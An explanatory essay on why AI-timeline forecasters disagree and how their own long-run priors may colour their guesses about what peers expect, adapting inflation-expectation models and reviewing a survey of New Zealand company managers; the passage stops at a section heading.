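# How forecasters' own priors shape what they think their peers expect from AI

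## Own forecasts, beliefs about peers' forecasts, and priors

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability, such as doing most paid work as well as people. Companies, governments and research groups survey experts for these forecasts, and the answers often differ by decades. Each forecaster also has some idea of what the rest of the field expects. That idea may be based on real knowledge of the field, or it may partly reflect the forecaster's own assumptions about the long run. Economists encountered this problem earlier in forecasts of inflation and growth, and most of the concepts in this section come from their work.

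Ruth and Henrik are two invented forecasters who read the same AI news: model releases, test scores, and charts of how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own. A survey with several hundred respondents asks them in what year AI will be able to do most paid work as well as people. Ruth answers 2030 and Henrik answers 2050. The survey then asks each to guess the average answer of the other respondents. Ruth guesses 2035 and Henrik guesses 2045.

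Real forecasts differ by about as much. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives one forecaster's median as mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which had a median of 2047 for the harder milestone of machines that outperform people at every task.

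Ruth's 2030 and Henrik's 2050 are first-order beliefs, about what will happen. Their 2035 and 2045 are second-order beliefs, about what others expect. Ruth may also have a view about what Henrik thinks she expects, and the levels continue without end. Beliefs at the second level and above are called higher-order beliefs. In *Do You Know That I Know That You Know…?*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues trace the interest in such beliefs to Keynes, who observed that a successful investor has to anticipate what other investors will think is a good investment. They asked company managers in New Zealand for their own inflation forecasts and then for their beliefs about other managers' forecasts.

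Asking about the second level is useful for AI because the answers can be checked much sooner. Nobody can score Ruth's forecast of 2030 for years, but the organisers can calculate the average of her peers' forecasts on the day the survey closes. She and Henrik gave different guesses for what is practically the same number in a survey of that size, so at least one of them was wrong. Suppose the average turns out to be 2040. Each has then missed by five years in the direction of their own forecast. Each may have read their own view into everybody else, but the two answers do not establish this.

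### Disagreement and uncertainty

Disagreement is the spread of forecasts across people, while uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that one person considers possible. Coibion and colleagues remark that economists sometimes treat the two as interchangeable. An example with five invented forecasts shows why this is a mistake.

In this example, five members of the panel, including Ruth and Henrik, forecast two milestones: the one about paid work and a robot that can tidy any kitchen. For each milestone, they each give a central year and a range around it. The table shows both kinds of spread as standard deviations, roughly the typical distance from the average.

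| Milestone | The five central years | Uncertainty (each person's own spread) | Disagreement (spread of the central years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most paid work | 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050 | 1 year | 7.1 years |
| Kitchen robot | 2038, 2039, 2040, 2041, 2042 | 7 years | 1.4 years |

On paid work, five people are each nearly certain of different years, so at most one of them can be about right. On the robot, they give similar answers, but each is very unsure. Yet the average year is 2040 in both rows, and pooling the five ranges gives the same overall spread. The pooled variance is the variance between people's estimates plus the variance within each person's range, which is 50 + 1 = 51 for paid work and 2 + 49 = 51 for the robot, or a standard deviation of about 7.1 years in both cases. A reader who gets only the average and the overall spread cannot tell disagreement among confident people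 from shared uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reporting disagreement and individual uncertainty separately for AI experts.

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, distinguished disagreement among forecasters from the uncertainty each forecaster feels. They sketched three forecasters' probability curves in all four combinations of high and low agreement with high and low uncertainty. They were responding to economists who took wide disagreement among inflation forecasts as a sign that the forecasters felt unsure. They objected that a single predicted number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so researchers need to test whether disagreement indicates uncertainty by asking forecasters for probabilities.

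Zarnowitz and Lambros saw a reason why forecasters' confidence and their agreement with one another might move together. People should grow more confident and agree more closely after a run of good forecasts, and do the reverse after a run of failures. That link depends on a record of past successes and failures, and Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no such record for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI that can do most valuable work at human level or better. Close agreement on an AGI date is therefore weak evidence of confidence, and some of it may come from forecasters who dislike departing from the prevailing view, as Zarnowitz and Lambros suspected of economists.

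A prior assumption that a forecaster never questions shifts the central year of their forecast without widening its range. Panel members who hold different assumptions of this kind can disagree widely even though each feels sure of their own forecast.

### Why the same evidence can produce different dates

The simplest reason two forecasters differ is that they have seen different evidence. A public signal is evidence that everyone sees, such as a published test score. A private signal is evidence that only one forecaster sees, such as when an engineer watches an unreleased model fail at a task and tells nobody. Ruth and Henrik have only public signals, yet their forecasts still differ by twenty years.

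Words can account for part of such a gap. Sarma and colleagues note that two ways of describing full automation have produced median dates many decades apart among the same population of researchers. But they also hold that a good deal of disagreement survives when definitions and information are the same, among people with similar training who work in the same organisations. (Language models drafted most of that report, with human researchers directing and checking, and the claim is better taken as an informed judgement than as a measurement.)

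The remaining factor is the forecaster's long-run prior, the outcome they lean towards before weighing current evidence. This prior then influences the forecast. Ruth may assume that today's methods will be enough, given more computing power and data, while Henrik may assume that something essential has yet to be invented. If both see a chart of rising AI performance, they accept it as accurate, but Ruth expects the trend to continue and Henrik expects it to slow.

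Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, also divide the causes of disagreement into differences in information and differences in priors or models. They argue that priors should matter most at long range, because news about the present is a poor guide to a distant date. In a simple example with realistic numbers for the American economy, less than a third of what a forecaster learns today still bears on the forecast 24 months out. That fraction does not apply to AI, because it depends on growth or inflation returning to a normal level, and AI capability has no such level. But a weaker version of the argument still holds, since a forecaster's prior can influence a predicted date more when current evidence constrains that date only loosely.

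Much of economic theory rules this explanation out through the common prior assumption, which holds that people with the same information would have the same beliefs. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* presents this as one rigorous account of disagreement, in which reasonable and honest people disagree only because they have received different information. Under this assumption, if Ruth and Henrik had identical evidence, they could give different dates only if one of them had reasoned badly.

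With private signals, Henrik and Ruth could differ, but not for long once they started talking. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2009) sets out the reasoning, which goes back to a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. Henrik hears Ruth say 2030. Since he believes that she started with the same prior and reasons as well as he does, he concludes that she must have seen something that points to an earlier year, so he moves to, say, 2044. Ruth hears Henrik say 2050 and, by the same reasoning, moves later, to 2036. The new dates give each of them more information, so they keep revising until they name the same year. People with a common prior can therefore disagree before they share their forecasts, but if each is rational and knows the other is, they cannot both openly acknowledge a difference and keep it.

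People do seem to live with differences of that kind. Sethi and Yildiz cite polls from the murder trial of O. J. Simpson, which the American public followed closely. During jury selection, 54% of white respondents and 10% of black respondents thought him guilty or probably guilty. By the end of the closing arguments the figures were 70% and 12%, so the gap had grown from 44 to 58 points even though both groups had followed the same trial. Days after the verdict it was still 48 points. Different priors would produce this pattern, but so would systematic errors in handling probabilities, an alternative that Aumann allowed for, and we cannot separate the two explanations using these polls.

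Whether differing priors can be rational is an older debate. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that they cannot. Morris (2008), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities. A reader of an AI survey doesn't need to settle this debate, only to know whether the respondents' priors differ and whether the respondents can see one another's.

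Forecasters usually cannot observe each other's long-run priors. These private priors make the conversation above less informative. Suppose Ruth gives her prior and her evidence equal weight. Her forecast of 2030 might combine a prior of 2027 with evidence pointing to 2033, or a prior of 2033 with evidence pointing to 2027. If Henrik knew her prior, he could work out her evidence from her forecast. Without it, he has to guess how much of the forecast reflects her evidence and how much reflects her prior.

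Henrik guesses at his peers' priors using limited evidence (articles, conversations, conference talks) and his own prior, which he knows well. If Henrik's own prior is 2060, the evidence suggests that his peers' average is 2040, and he settles on 2048, he has given his own prior a weight of 0.4 and the evidence 0.6. The 0.4 is his own-prior weight, written as ω′ in the next section's model. This weight runs from 0, where he ignores his own prior, to 1, where he assumes that everybody shares it. Some weight is sensible because Henrik is himself an example of what people in his field believe, and that example is more informative the less he knows about the others. Projection is only the weight beyond what the evidence justifies. If the evidence justified a weight of 0.1, he should have said 2042, and the remaining six years are projection.

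### Three questions

The claim that forecasters read their own priors into their peers is about how much weight they give those priors, so testing it requires a standard for how much weight would be reasonable. Someone who forecasts early dates for AI and expects peers' dates to be somewhat early too is not necessarily making a mistake.

To show projection, a survey has to separate people's priors from their evidence. It can do this by asking for more than a date and a guess about others' dates, or by giving some respondents information that others do not get and seeing which answers change. Comparing people's own dates with their guesses about others is not enough, because the two can line up without any projection. If Ruth had a private signal that moved her own date earlier, she would also reasonably think that other people had seen similar things and moved their dates too.

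Projection might keep forecasters' timelines apart by limiting what they learn from each other. If Henrik believes that most of the field starts from his own assumptions, he can dismiss Ruth as an exception and stay at 2050. But differing priors can keep two people apart even without projection. Henrik could know precisely what every colleague thinks, know he is in a small minority, and still say 2050 because he trusts his own starting point more than theirs. So projection could be common among forecasters and still do little to keep their dates apart.

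Why forecasters disagree affects how a reader should use a survey such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) when they expect AGI. If the dates differ because respondents have different evidence, the average combines that evidence, and getting respondents to share what they know should narrow the spread. If the dates differ because of priors, the average depends heavily on who was invited, and more discussion may not change anyone's forecast. Sarma and colleagues similarly write that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree over facts, theoretical models or values.

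Beliefs about peers also reach policymakers less formally. An official who cannot run a survey might ask five experts what the field thinks. If the experts project their own views onto their peers, their answers will partly reflect those views. An official who also asks for their personal forecasts will then count the same views twice.

Even a careful survey team can mistake one kind of belief for another. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its long-running expert panel, thanked the institute for revising its report after such an error. The question had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress. Their answers were therefore second-order beliefs, although they resembled forecasts about AI.

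## A model of how a forecaster's prior enters the guess about peers

Henrik guessed his peers' average prior by mixing his own prior with what he had read and heard. Coibion and colleagues included this kind of mixing in a mathematical model of how company managers forecast inflation. They started from a simpler model in which forecasters have different evidence but no long-run priors.

### Signals without priors

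The forecasters want to know a quantity m, such as the year in which AI will be able to do most paid work. Everybody sees a public signal y, which equals m plus a random error. Forecaster i also sees a private signal x_i, which equals m plus an error that affects only that person. The errors are independent of one another and follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The best estimate of m is then a weighted average:

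estimate = (1 − δ)y + δx_i

A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and the weight δ is the private signal's share of the two signals' total precision. For example, δ is 0.5 if the two signals are equally precise and 0.8 if the private signal is four times as precise as the public one.

Ines, another invented forecaster, works at an AI company. Published test results point to 2040, while internal experiments that her peers haven't seen point to 2034. She considers the two equally precise, so her estimate is 2037.

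Next she has to guess the average estimate of her peers. She knows that all of them gave a weight of 1 − δ to the same published results. They gave the rest of the weight to private signals that she cannot see. In a large group the errors in those private signals cancel out, so their average is m itself, and the average estimate is (1 − δ)y + δm. Ines doesn't know m, but she has an estimate of it, so she puts that in its place:

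guess about the average = (1 − δ)y + δ((1 − δ)y + δx_i) = (1 − δ²)y + δ²x_i

Ines's guess is 2038.5. Her internal experiments had a weight of 0.5 in her own estimate but have only 0.25 in her guess, because her peers haven't seen them. They help her guess only because they are evidence about m, which her peers' private signals also reflect. At each further level, the private signal's weight falls, to δ³, then δ⁴, and so on. At the fourth level, her experiments have a weight of about 6%, and the published results get nearly all the weight.

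The table adds two colleagues who saw different private signals.

| Private signal | Own estimate | Guess about the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 2037 | 2038.5 |
| 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 2048 | 2044 | 2042 |

Each guess lies halfway between the person's own estimate and 2040. In general, the guess equals (1 − δ)y + δ × (own estimate), where y and δ are the same for everybody. A plot of guesses against estimates is therefore a straight line with slope δ, and their correlation is 1. People in this model differ only in their private signals, and a change in the signal moves the guess by δ times as much as it moves the estimate.

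Nobody in the table is projecting, so even a perfect correlation between people's own dates and their guesses about others does not prove projection. The guesses in the table also span only 3.5 years, while people's own dates span 7.

The model also limits how much people can disagree. Coibion and colleagues calculate disagreement and uncertainty from the same noise in private signals, so the two are equal in their equations. The textbook formula for a person's remaining error gives a larger uncertainty. When the signals are equally precise, the variance of estimates across people is half the variance each person should assign to their own error. On either calculation, disagreement should not exceed individual uncertainty. Among the managers in the survey it did, and their guesses about their peers were not perfectly correlated with their own forecasts, so the model needed another source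 of differences between people.

### Adding long-run priors

For that source they used work by Patton and Timmermann, who had studied the firm Consensus Economics' monthly polls of private forecasters. The data covered American economic growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008, with an average of 26 respondents. Respondents forecast each calendar year repeatedly, from 24 months to one month before it ended, so the researchers could see how disagreement about a single outcome changed as the outcome approached. The table gives the average standard deviation across forecasters, in percentage points.

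| Months before the end of the year | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

In the data, forecasters disagree most at the longest horizons. If they differed only in their information, their disagreement should instead shrink towards zero as the horizon lengthens. Today's news is of little use for predicting growth or inflation two years ahead, so forecasters who agreed about the normal rate would all predict something close to it.

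The forecasters also tended to stay on the same side of the average from year to year. Patton and Timmermann sorted them into thirds each year and checked who stayed in the same third the next year, which would happen a third of the time by chance. For growth forecasts made more than a year ahead, forecasters in the highest third stayed there 66% of the time, and those in the lowest third stayed there 58% of the time. For inflation, the figures were 70% and 60%. Getting news early wouldn't keep a forecaster above the average year after year, though it might put them there once.

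To account for these patterns, they assumed that each forecaster calculates a forecast from the data and then pulls it towards a personal long-run prior, μ_i:

forecast = ωμ_i + (1 − ω)(signal estimate)

The prior's weight, ω, depends on how large an error the forecaster expects from the signal estimate. If V is the expected squared error and k² is a constant, then ω = V/(k² + V). Two years ahead, V is large, so the prior has a large weight. As the date approaches, V falls and the weight shifts to the signal estimate. In the inflation model, the prior's weight is 5% at three months and under 1% at one month.

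The evidence for this model is better for growth than for inflation. The growth version passed a test of overall fit, and it fitted almost as well when the researchers removed all differences in private signals. When they removed the differences in priors instead, it fitted badly at all but the shortest horizons. The inflation version failed the test of fit because forecasters disagreed more in the last few months than the model predicted. For both series, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that everyone had the same prior, but not that everyone had the same signals. The failure to reject equal signals means little for inflation, because the estimated difference in signals was 0.49 with a standard error of 14.

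It is also unclear what μ_i represents. A forecaster who leans towards 3% growth may be convinced of that figure, or may use a statistical model or a period of history that yields it. With 18 years of data, the researchers could not tell these possibilities apart. The distinction may not matter much for guessing what others will say, since peers cannot easily see any of these things.

The weight ω can also change over time. In recessions, forecasters disagreed more about growth, and the model fitted this best when the weight on priors rose in bad times. The researchers measured bad times by the gap in yields between riskier and safer corporate bonds. They found no such change in the weight for inflation, although disagreement about inflation also rose in bad times.

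We cannot use these estimates to set the size of ω for an AI forecast, because AI capability has no normal level to return to. But they do support the assumption that experts who follow the same news can keep different long-run views for years. The forecasters' views did not converge over the 18 years of the study.

Suppose Ines's long-run prior for AI is 2060 because she expects some essential part of intelligence to take decades to work out. If ω is 0.5, her forecast is 2048.5, halfway between that prior and her signal estimate of 2037. This is later than both of her signals, which point to 2040 or earlier.

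Coibion and colleagues added priors late in their work on managers. Their 2018 working paper presented the basic model and a variant in which people reason only a few steps about what others think, and its introduction does not mention long-run priors. The researchers therefore already knew which facts the basic model could not explain when they added priors. The extended model can reproduce those facts, but this is weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction would have been.

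### Guessing the average prior

Ines's peers also pull their forecasts towards their own priors. If they all use the same ω, their average forecast is ω times their average prior plus (1 − ω) times their average signal estimate. Ines has guessed 2038.5 for the average signal estimate, but she also needs a guess for the average prior, which nobody can observe.

Coibion and colleagues assume that each forecaster has some evidence about the average prior in the form of a noisy private signal, ς_i. For Ines, this could be an impression from articles and conference talks that people in her field lean towards 2045. Her own prior may also influence her guess:

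guess about the average prior = ω′μ_i + (1 − ω′)ς_i

Here ω′ is the own-prior weight from Henrik's example, so Ines's guess is 2045 if ω′ is 0 and 2060 if it is 1. Combining the guess about the average prior with the guess about the average signal estimate gives a formula for the second-order belief:

guess about peers = ω(ω′μ_i + (1 − ω′)ς_i) + (1 − ω)((1 − δ²)y + δ²x_i)

For Ines, with ω at 0.5, the result is halfway between her guess about the average prior and 2038.5.

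| Own-prior weight ω′ | Guess about the average prior | Guess about peers' average forecast | Compared with her own forecast of 2048.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2045 | 2041.75 | 6.75 years earlier |
| 0.5 | 2052.5 | 2045.5 | 3 years earlier |
| 1 | 2060 | 2049.25 | 0.75 years later |

This example simplifies the published model, in which managers set prices and forecast the average price that results. Here the forecasters predict an event that their answers don't affect.

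In the bottom row, Ines gives her own prior as much weight as possible, and her guess about her peers is still later than her own forecast. This is because she thinks her peers share her late prior but doesn't think they have all seen her experiments, which point to an earlier date. The distance between a person's forecast and their guess about others is therefore a poor measure of projection. Here the distance is smallest at an ω′ of 0.9, where the two dates coincide, and that value of ω′ would be different if her experiments had pointed to a different year.

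The managers in the published model know that their own forecasts lean towards their priors and that other managers' forecasts lean towards other priors, so they try to remove their own prior when they guess what others expect. They at least partly succeed unless ω′ is 1. If Ines's prior moved ten years later, to 2070, her own forecast would move five years later. Her guess about her peers would move by 2.5 years if ω′ were 0.5, and not at all if ω′ were 0. Evidence that forecasters have different long-run priors is therefore not evidence that they project those priors onto their peers. Coibion and colleagues give managers' removal of their own priors as one reason why their guesses about each other varied less than their own forecasts.

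In their formula, ω′ rises as the evidence about peers gets noisier:

ω′ = V_ς/(γ′² + V_ς)

V_ς is the variance of the error in ς_i. If everyone knew the average prior exactly, V_ς and ω′ would both be 0. The other term, γ′, represents how strongly a manager prefers their own prior, and a smaller value means more weight on the prior. (The paper's appendix states that a value of zero for the corresponding constant in ω means relying only on signals, but in the formula zero puts all the weight on the prior. Anyone reusing the model should follow the formula.) Because γ′ can take any value, the formula does not determine how large ω′ should be. That requires a separate argument about what people can infer from their own views.

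A private signal loses weight at each higher level of belief, but the guess about the average prior stays the same. Suppose someone asks Ines what her peers think the average forecast is. Her private experiments have a weight of only δ³, or one eighth, in the part of her answer that comes from signals. Her guess about the average prior stays at 2052.5 if ω′ is 0.5. Some of her peers will overestimate the average prior and others will underestimate it, but in this model those errors cancel out, so she expects their average guess to be correct.

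Once the model includes priors, forecasts and guesses about peers are no longer perfectly correlated. Tomas has the same impression of the field as Ines, but his prior is 2050 and his private signal points to 2054. His signal estimate is 2047, so his forecast is 2048.5, the same as hers. If both have an ω′ of 0, he guesses 2044.25 for their peers and she guesses 2041.75. If both have an ω′ of 1, he guesses 2046.75 and she guesses 2049.25. Her forecast combines a late prior with early evidence, while his prior and private signal are only four years apart.

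They do agree when ω′ is 0.5, but only because δ is also 0.5 in this example. A forecaster's prior and private signal then both lose half their weight between the forecast and the guess, so two people with the same forecast make different guesses only if they have different impressions of the field. An imperfect correlation therefore shows that people differ in more than their private signals, but it does not reveal the value of ω′.

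A single pair of answers cannot reveal it either. Ines might say 2048.5 for herself and 2045.5 for her peers because ω′ is 0.5 and she has heard that the field leans towards 2045. She would give the same two answers with an ω′ of 0 if she had heard that the field leans towards 2052.5. In the second case she would not be projecting, though she might be badly informed about her colleagues.

Coibion and colleagues acknowledge that their survey left too many unknowns to estimate the model's parameters. They suggest asking people what they expect in the long run and what they think others expect. A researcher could then plot many forecasters' guesses about the average prior against their own priors. In this model, the slope of the line would be ω′.

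This works only because the model assumes a forecaster's evidence about the field is unrelated to their own prior. In practice, Ines may spend her time with colleagues who share her doubts. Her impression would then put the field's forecast too late, however she weighs her own prior, and the slope would overstate ω′.

### When the outcome depends on other people's expectations

Ines's own forecast is 2048.5 in every row of the table above. Changing ω′ changes only her guess about what her peers expect, because their beliefs don't affect the date she is trying to predict. In this simplified model, stronger projection would not change disagreement about AI timelines.

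The published model gives a different result because of the way companies set prices. A company that charges much more than its competitors loses customers, so a manager cares about what other companies will charge as well as about underlying economic conditions. The model represents this as

price = (1 − α)(estimate of m) + α(forecast of the average price)

The quantity m now stands for economic conditions, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely companies try to match each other's prices. Economists call this strategic complementarity. Together, these pricing decisions produce the inflation that managers have to forecast.

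Each manager's forecast leans towards a long-run prior, and each manager sets a price partly by that forecast. The average price therefore depends on the average prior, with a weight of

θ = αω/(1 − α(1 − ω))

A manager who wants to forecast inflation now has to guess the average prior, and ω′ influences that guess. The manager's own prior therefore enters the forecast in two ways. It enters directly with weight ω, because forecasters lean towards their priors. It also enters indirectly, through the manager's reasoning about what other companies will do. That reasoning has a weight of 1 − ω in the forecast, the average prior has a weight of θ within it, and the manager's own prior has a weight of ω′ in the guess about the average prior. The total weight is ω + (1 − ω)θω′, which appears in the published equation for disagreement:

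disagreement = uncertainty + (ω + (1 − ω)θω′)² × V_μ

Disagreement and uncertainty are variances here, and V_μ is the variance of priors across managers. Coibion and colleagues assume that managers take their own priors as given, without considering that their own prior might differ from the average. The last term, which comes from the priors, therefore makes disagreement larger than uncertainty.

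A numerical example shows how much ω′ can add. The researchers estimated α at about 0.7 from managers' answers to hypothetical questions about pricing. If ω is 0.5 and managers' priors about inflation have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so that V_μ is 4, then θ is about 0.54.

| Own-prior weight ω′ | Total weight on own prior | Variance that priors add to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
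| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 2.4 |

Priors add more than twice as much to disagreement about inflation itself when managers give their own prior full weight in guessing their peers' beliefs than when they give it none. Managers with a high prior who think others share it expect other companies to raise prices more, so they forecast higher inflation.

The uncertainty term partly offsets this effect. The derivation in the paper's appendix shows that part of that term comes from errors in managers' evidence about the average prior. A manager with a higher ω′ relies less on that evidence, so its errors do less to spread forecasts apart. With the values above, a higher ω′ always widens disagreement overall as long as the variance of those errors is less than about 1.9 times the variance of the priors. If that evidence is very unreliable, some projection could bring managers'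 forecasts closer together.

The widening also depends heavily on α. If α were 0.2 instead of 0.7, full projection would raise the variance due to priors from 1.0 to only about 1.2. If α were 0, θ would also be 0, and ω′ would disappear from the equation.

Applying the model to AI therefore requires asking how far the predicted outcome depends on what people expect from one another. For next year's spending on AI data centres, the link could be strong, since a company may build more because it expects its rivals to. The same is largely true of a chip maker's share price, since investors try to anticipate each other. In such cases people's actions may also change what others know. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) analyses this complication for games between small numbers of players.

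Expectations can also affect the year in which AI can do most paid work, but less directly. They can influence investment, and more money for computing and research may bring the date forward. But the date also depends on other things, such as the difficulty of the remaining research problems, which forecasters' beliefs about each other don't change. For technical milestones, α is probably low, so this mechanism would add little to disagreement even if forecasters projected their priors strongly.

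## How the model was tested on company managers' inflation forecasts

Coibion and colleagues surveyed company managers in New Zealand between late 2017 and mid-2018. They invited 10,100 companies with at least six employees, and 1,025 took part (the paper's tables give 1,032). Research assistants interviewed each general manager by telephone. Three months later, 515 of the managers took part again in return for a gift voucher, a ticket for dinner and entertainment, and entry into a prize draw.

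Each manager spread probabilities over 16 ranges for the change in prices over the next 12 months, from a fall of more than 25% to a rise of more than 25%. The researchers used the mean of these probabilities as the manager's forecast and their standard deviation as the manager's uncertainty. Managers then assigned probabilities in the same way to the price changes that other managers across the economy expected. In 2020 the researchers randomised the order of the two questions in a new sample of about 1,000 companies, and the order made no detectable difference.

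The second question is ambiguous, which matters for anyone who reuses it. It asked managers for probabilities of "ranges of beliefs that other managers might hold". Managers could have answered with their own uncertainty about the typical forecast, or with how much they thought forecasts varied. The researchers interpret the answers as uncertainty. If managers were instead describing how much forecasts varied, they thought their peers' forecasts typically lay within a percentage point of the average, but the actual figure was about three points.

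### Own forecasts and guesses about other managers

| First round, in percentage points | Own forecast | Guess about other managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| Disagreement (spread across managers) | 3.06 | 2.43 |
| Uncertainty (each manager's own spread) | 1.11 | 0.89 |

The two averages are so close that chance could explain the difference. Consumer prices were rising by 2.2% in early 2018, so managers on average overestimated inflation but were nearly right about each other's forecasts. This does not rule out projection, because managers with high priors would overestimate others' forecasts, those with low priors would underestimate them, and the errors would cancel out. Only 2% of managers gave the same figure for themselves and for others.

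Managers who expected higher inflation also tended to think that others expected it. The correlation was 0.68, and the paper's chart shows a slope of 0.66, meaning that a manager whose own forecast was one point higher guessed about two thirds of a point higher for others. (The correlation and the spreads in the table imply a slope nearer 0.54. The chart may give extreme answers less weight.)

The paper's appendix divides these answers by company size.

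| Employees | Average own forecast | Average guess about others | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 0.88% | 1.50% | 0.00 |
| 11 to 49 | 3.98% | 3.96% | 0.66 |
| 50 or more | 5.96% | 5.51% | 0.01 |

Managers of the smallest and largest companies were guessing about the same population, but their average guesses differed by four points. Each group erred toward its own view, as Ruth and Henrik did. Within each group, however, a manager's own forecast did not help predict that manager's guess about others, as it should have if all managers had projected their personal priors onto their peers. One possible explanation is that managers generalised from companies like their own, which would make their evidence about their peers unrepresentative.

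Managers disagreed less in their guesses about each other's forecasts than in their own forecasts, and they were also more certain of those guesses. Both results fit the basic model without priors, in which the spread of the guesses divided by the spread of the forecasts equals δ, the weight on the private signal. This ratio was 0.80 when calculated from disagreement and 0.81 when calculated from uncertainty.

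This match disappeared in the second round, when managers were less sure about their peers than about inflation, with an uncertainty of 1.14 points against 0.89. That put the ratio above 1, which the basic model does not allow. Many of these managers had received new information in the experiment described below, so the second round was not an exact repeat of the first. Still, the finding that people are surer about their peers than about inflation is based on only one round of answers.

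Uncertainty was only about a third as large as disagreement, both for managers' own forecasts and for their guesses about others. The basic model predicts that uncertainty and disagreement should be equal.

### The information experiment

After the first set of questions, the researchers divided the managers into five groups. The 300 managers in the control group received no information. The researchers interviewed them first because they needed this group's averages to give to other groups. The second group learned the average forecast, 3.3%, and the third learned the average guess about other managers' forecasts, 3.5%. The fourth received both figures, and the fifth received the latest inflation rate. All the managers then gave new forecasts as single numbers.

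For each group, the researchers measured how much weight managers gave their earlier forecasts when making new ones. A weight of 1 means managers ignored the information, and a weight of 0 means they abandoned their earlier forecasts. With a weight of 0.5, two managers who started four points apart would end up two points apart.

| Information received | Weight on earlier own forecast | Weight on earlier guess about others |
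|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Average forecast | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Average guess about others' forecasts | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Both averages | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Latest inflation rate | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The control group's weight is below 1 mainly because the first question asked for a set of probabilities and the later one asked for a single number. When both answers were single numbers, the weight was 0.97.

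As the third row shows, managers who saw the average guess gave up almost all of their earlier view, while those who saw the average forecast kept much of theirs. This is surprising because the two averages were nearly identical, at 3.3% and 3.5%. The difference remained three months later, when the weight on managers' own earlier forecasts was 0.12 for those who saw the average guess and 0.46 for those who saw the average forecast.

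The basic model predicts the opposite. Guesses about others rely more on the public signal, which every manager already knows, so managers should learn less from the average guess than from the average forecast. The model could reproduce the result only if managers considered the average guess about ten times as precise as the average forecast, and the researchers see no reason why they would. Managers may also have misread an unfamiliar statement as an authoritative figure for inflation, which could produce the same result whichever model is right.

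### Rival explanations

Coibion and colleagues compared the basic model with five extensions. In this table, "yes" means that an explanation can produce the result for some parameter values, even if it does not match the size of the effect.

| Explanation | Similar averages | Imperfect correlation | Less disagreement about peers | Less uncertainty about peers | Uncertainty below disagreement | Stronger response to the average guess |
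|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Measurement error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Semi-public signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Overconfidence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limited depth of reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Long-run priors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Measurement error is the simplest alternative explanation. If managers report their beliefs carelessly, the random errors weaken the correlation and spread the answers out. But to account for the gap between disagreement and uncertainty, the variance of the errors would have to be about 6.5 times that of the true forecasts. The researchers estimate the ratio at 0.02, because control-group managers who gave a single-number forecast twice in one interview gave almost the same answer both times. That estimate is probably too low,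 since a manager can remember and repeat a careless answer.

A semi-public signal is news that reaches everyone in slightly different versions, for example through different industries. This gives people a second source of differences, so the correlation is no longer perfect. But managers would then be unsure what the common news was, and their uncertainty would exceed their disagreement.

Overconfident managers trust their private evidence too much. They feel sure of their forecasts, but noise in the evidence makes those forecasts differ, so disagreement exceeds uncertainty. Overconfidence could explain the whole gap only if managers thought their evidence was roughly ten times as precise as it is. Even then, private evidence would still be the only difference between them, so the correlation would remain perfect.

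To measure depth of reasoning, the researchers asked managers to choose a number from 0 to 100 and offered $500 to whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. A manager who expects the others to average 50 picks 33, one who expects them to pick 33 picks 22, and each further step gives a lower number. The researchers put managers who answered in under 20 seconds at level 0. In their version of this theory, people at levels 0 and 1 do not distinguish their own forecast from their guess about others. About 58% of managers were at those levels, but only 2% gave the same answer for both. The correlation between the two answers should have been perfect at level 0, but it was 0.48 and rose to 0.79 at level 5. The researchers caution that a number game may not measure the reasoning managers use for inflation.

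Long-run priors are the only explanation with a "yes" in every column. They raise disagreement above uncertainty and weaken the correlation, as the model's equations imply.

The average guess about others is relatively more informative about the average prior than the average forecast is, because private evidence, unlike priors, loses weight when managers guess what others expect. But the researchers' calculation describes each manager's starting point with a single number. It therefore doesn't distinguish managers with high priors from those whose evidence pointed to high inflation, although the two groups should react differently. This can make the measured weight on the earlier forecast too low, so the 0.09 figure may overstate how much managers learned from the average guess.

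Even so, the model has difficulty producing a gap as wide as 0.5 against 0.1 if managers consider both averages equally precise, though it can produce a stronger response to the average guess. For the model to match that gap, managers would need to consider the average guess about twice as precise, a much smaller difference than the tenfold one assumed in the basic model.

The experiment also provides weak evidence that managers gave some weight, ω′, to their own priors. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, if the two averages were equally precise, the measured weight for guesses about others could fall in this way only if ω′ were above zero. But the fall isn't evidence of this if managers simply trusted the average guess more, and giving some weight to one's own prior is reasonable anyway.

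### Why the survey could not measure ω′

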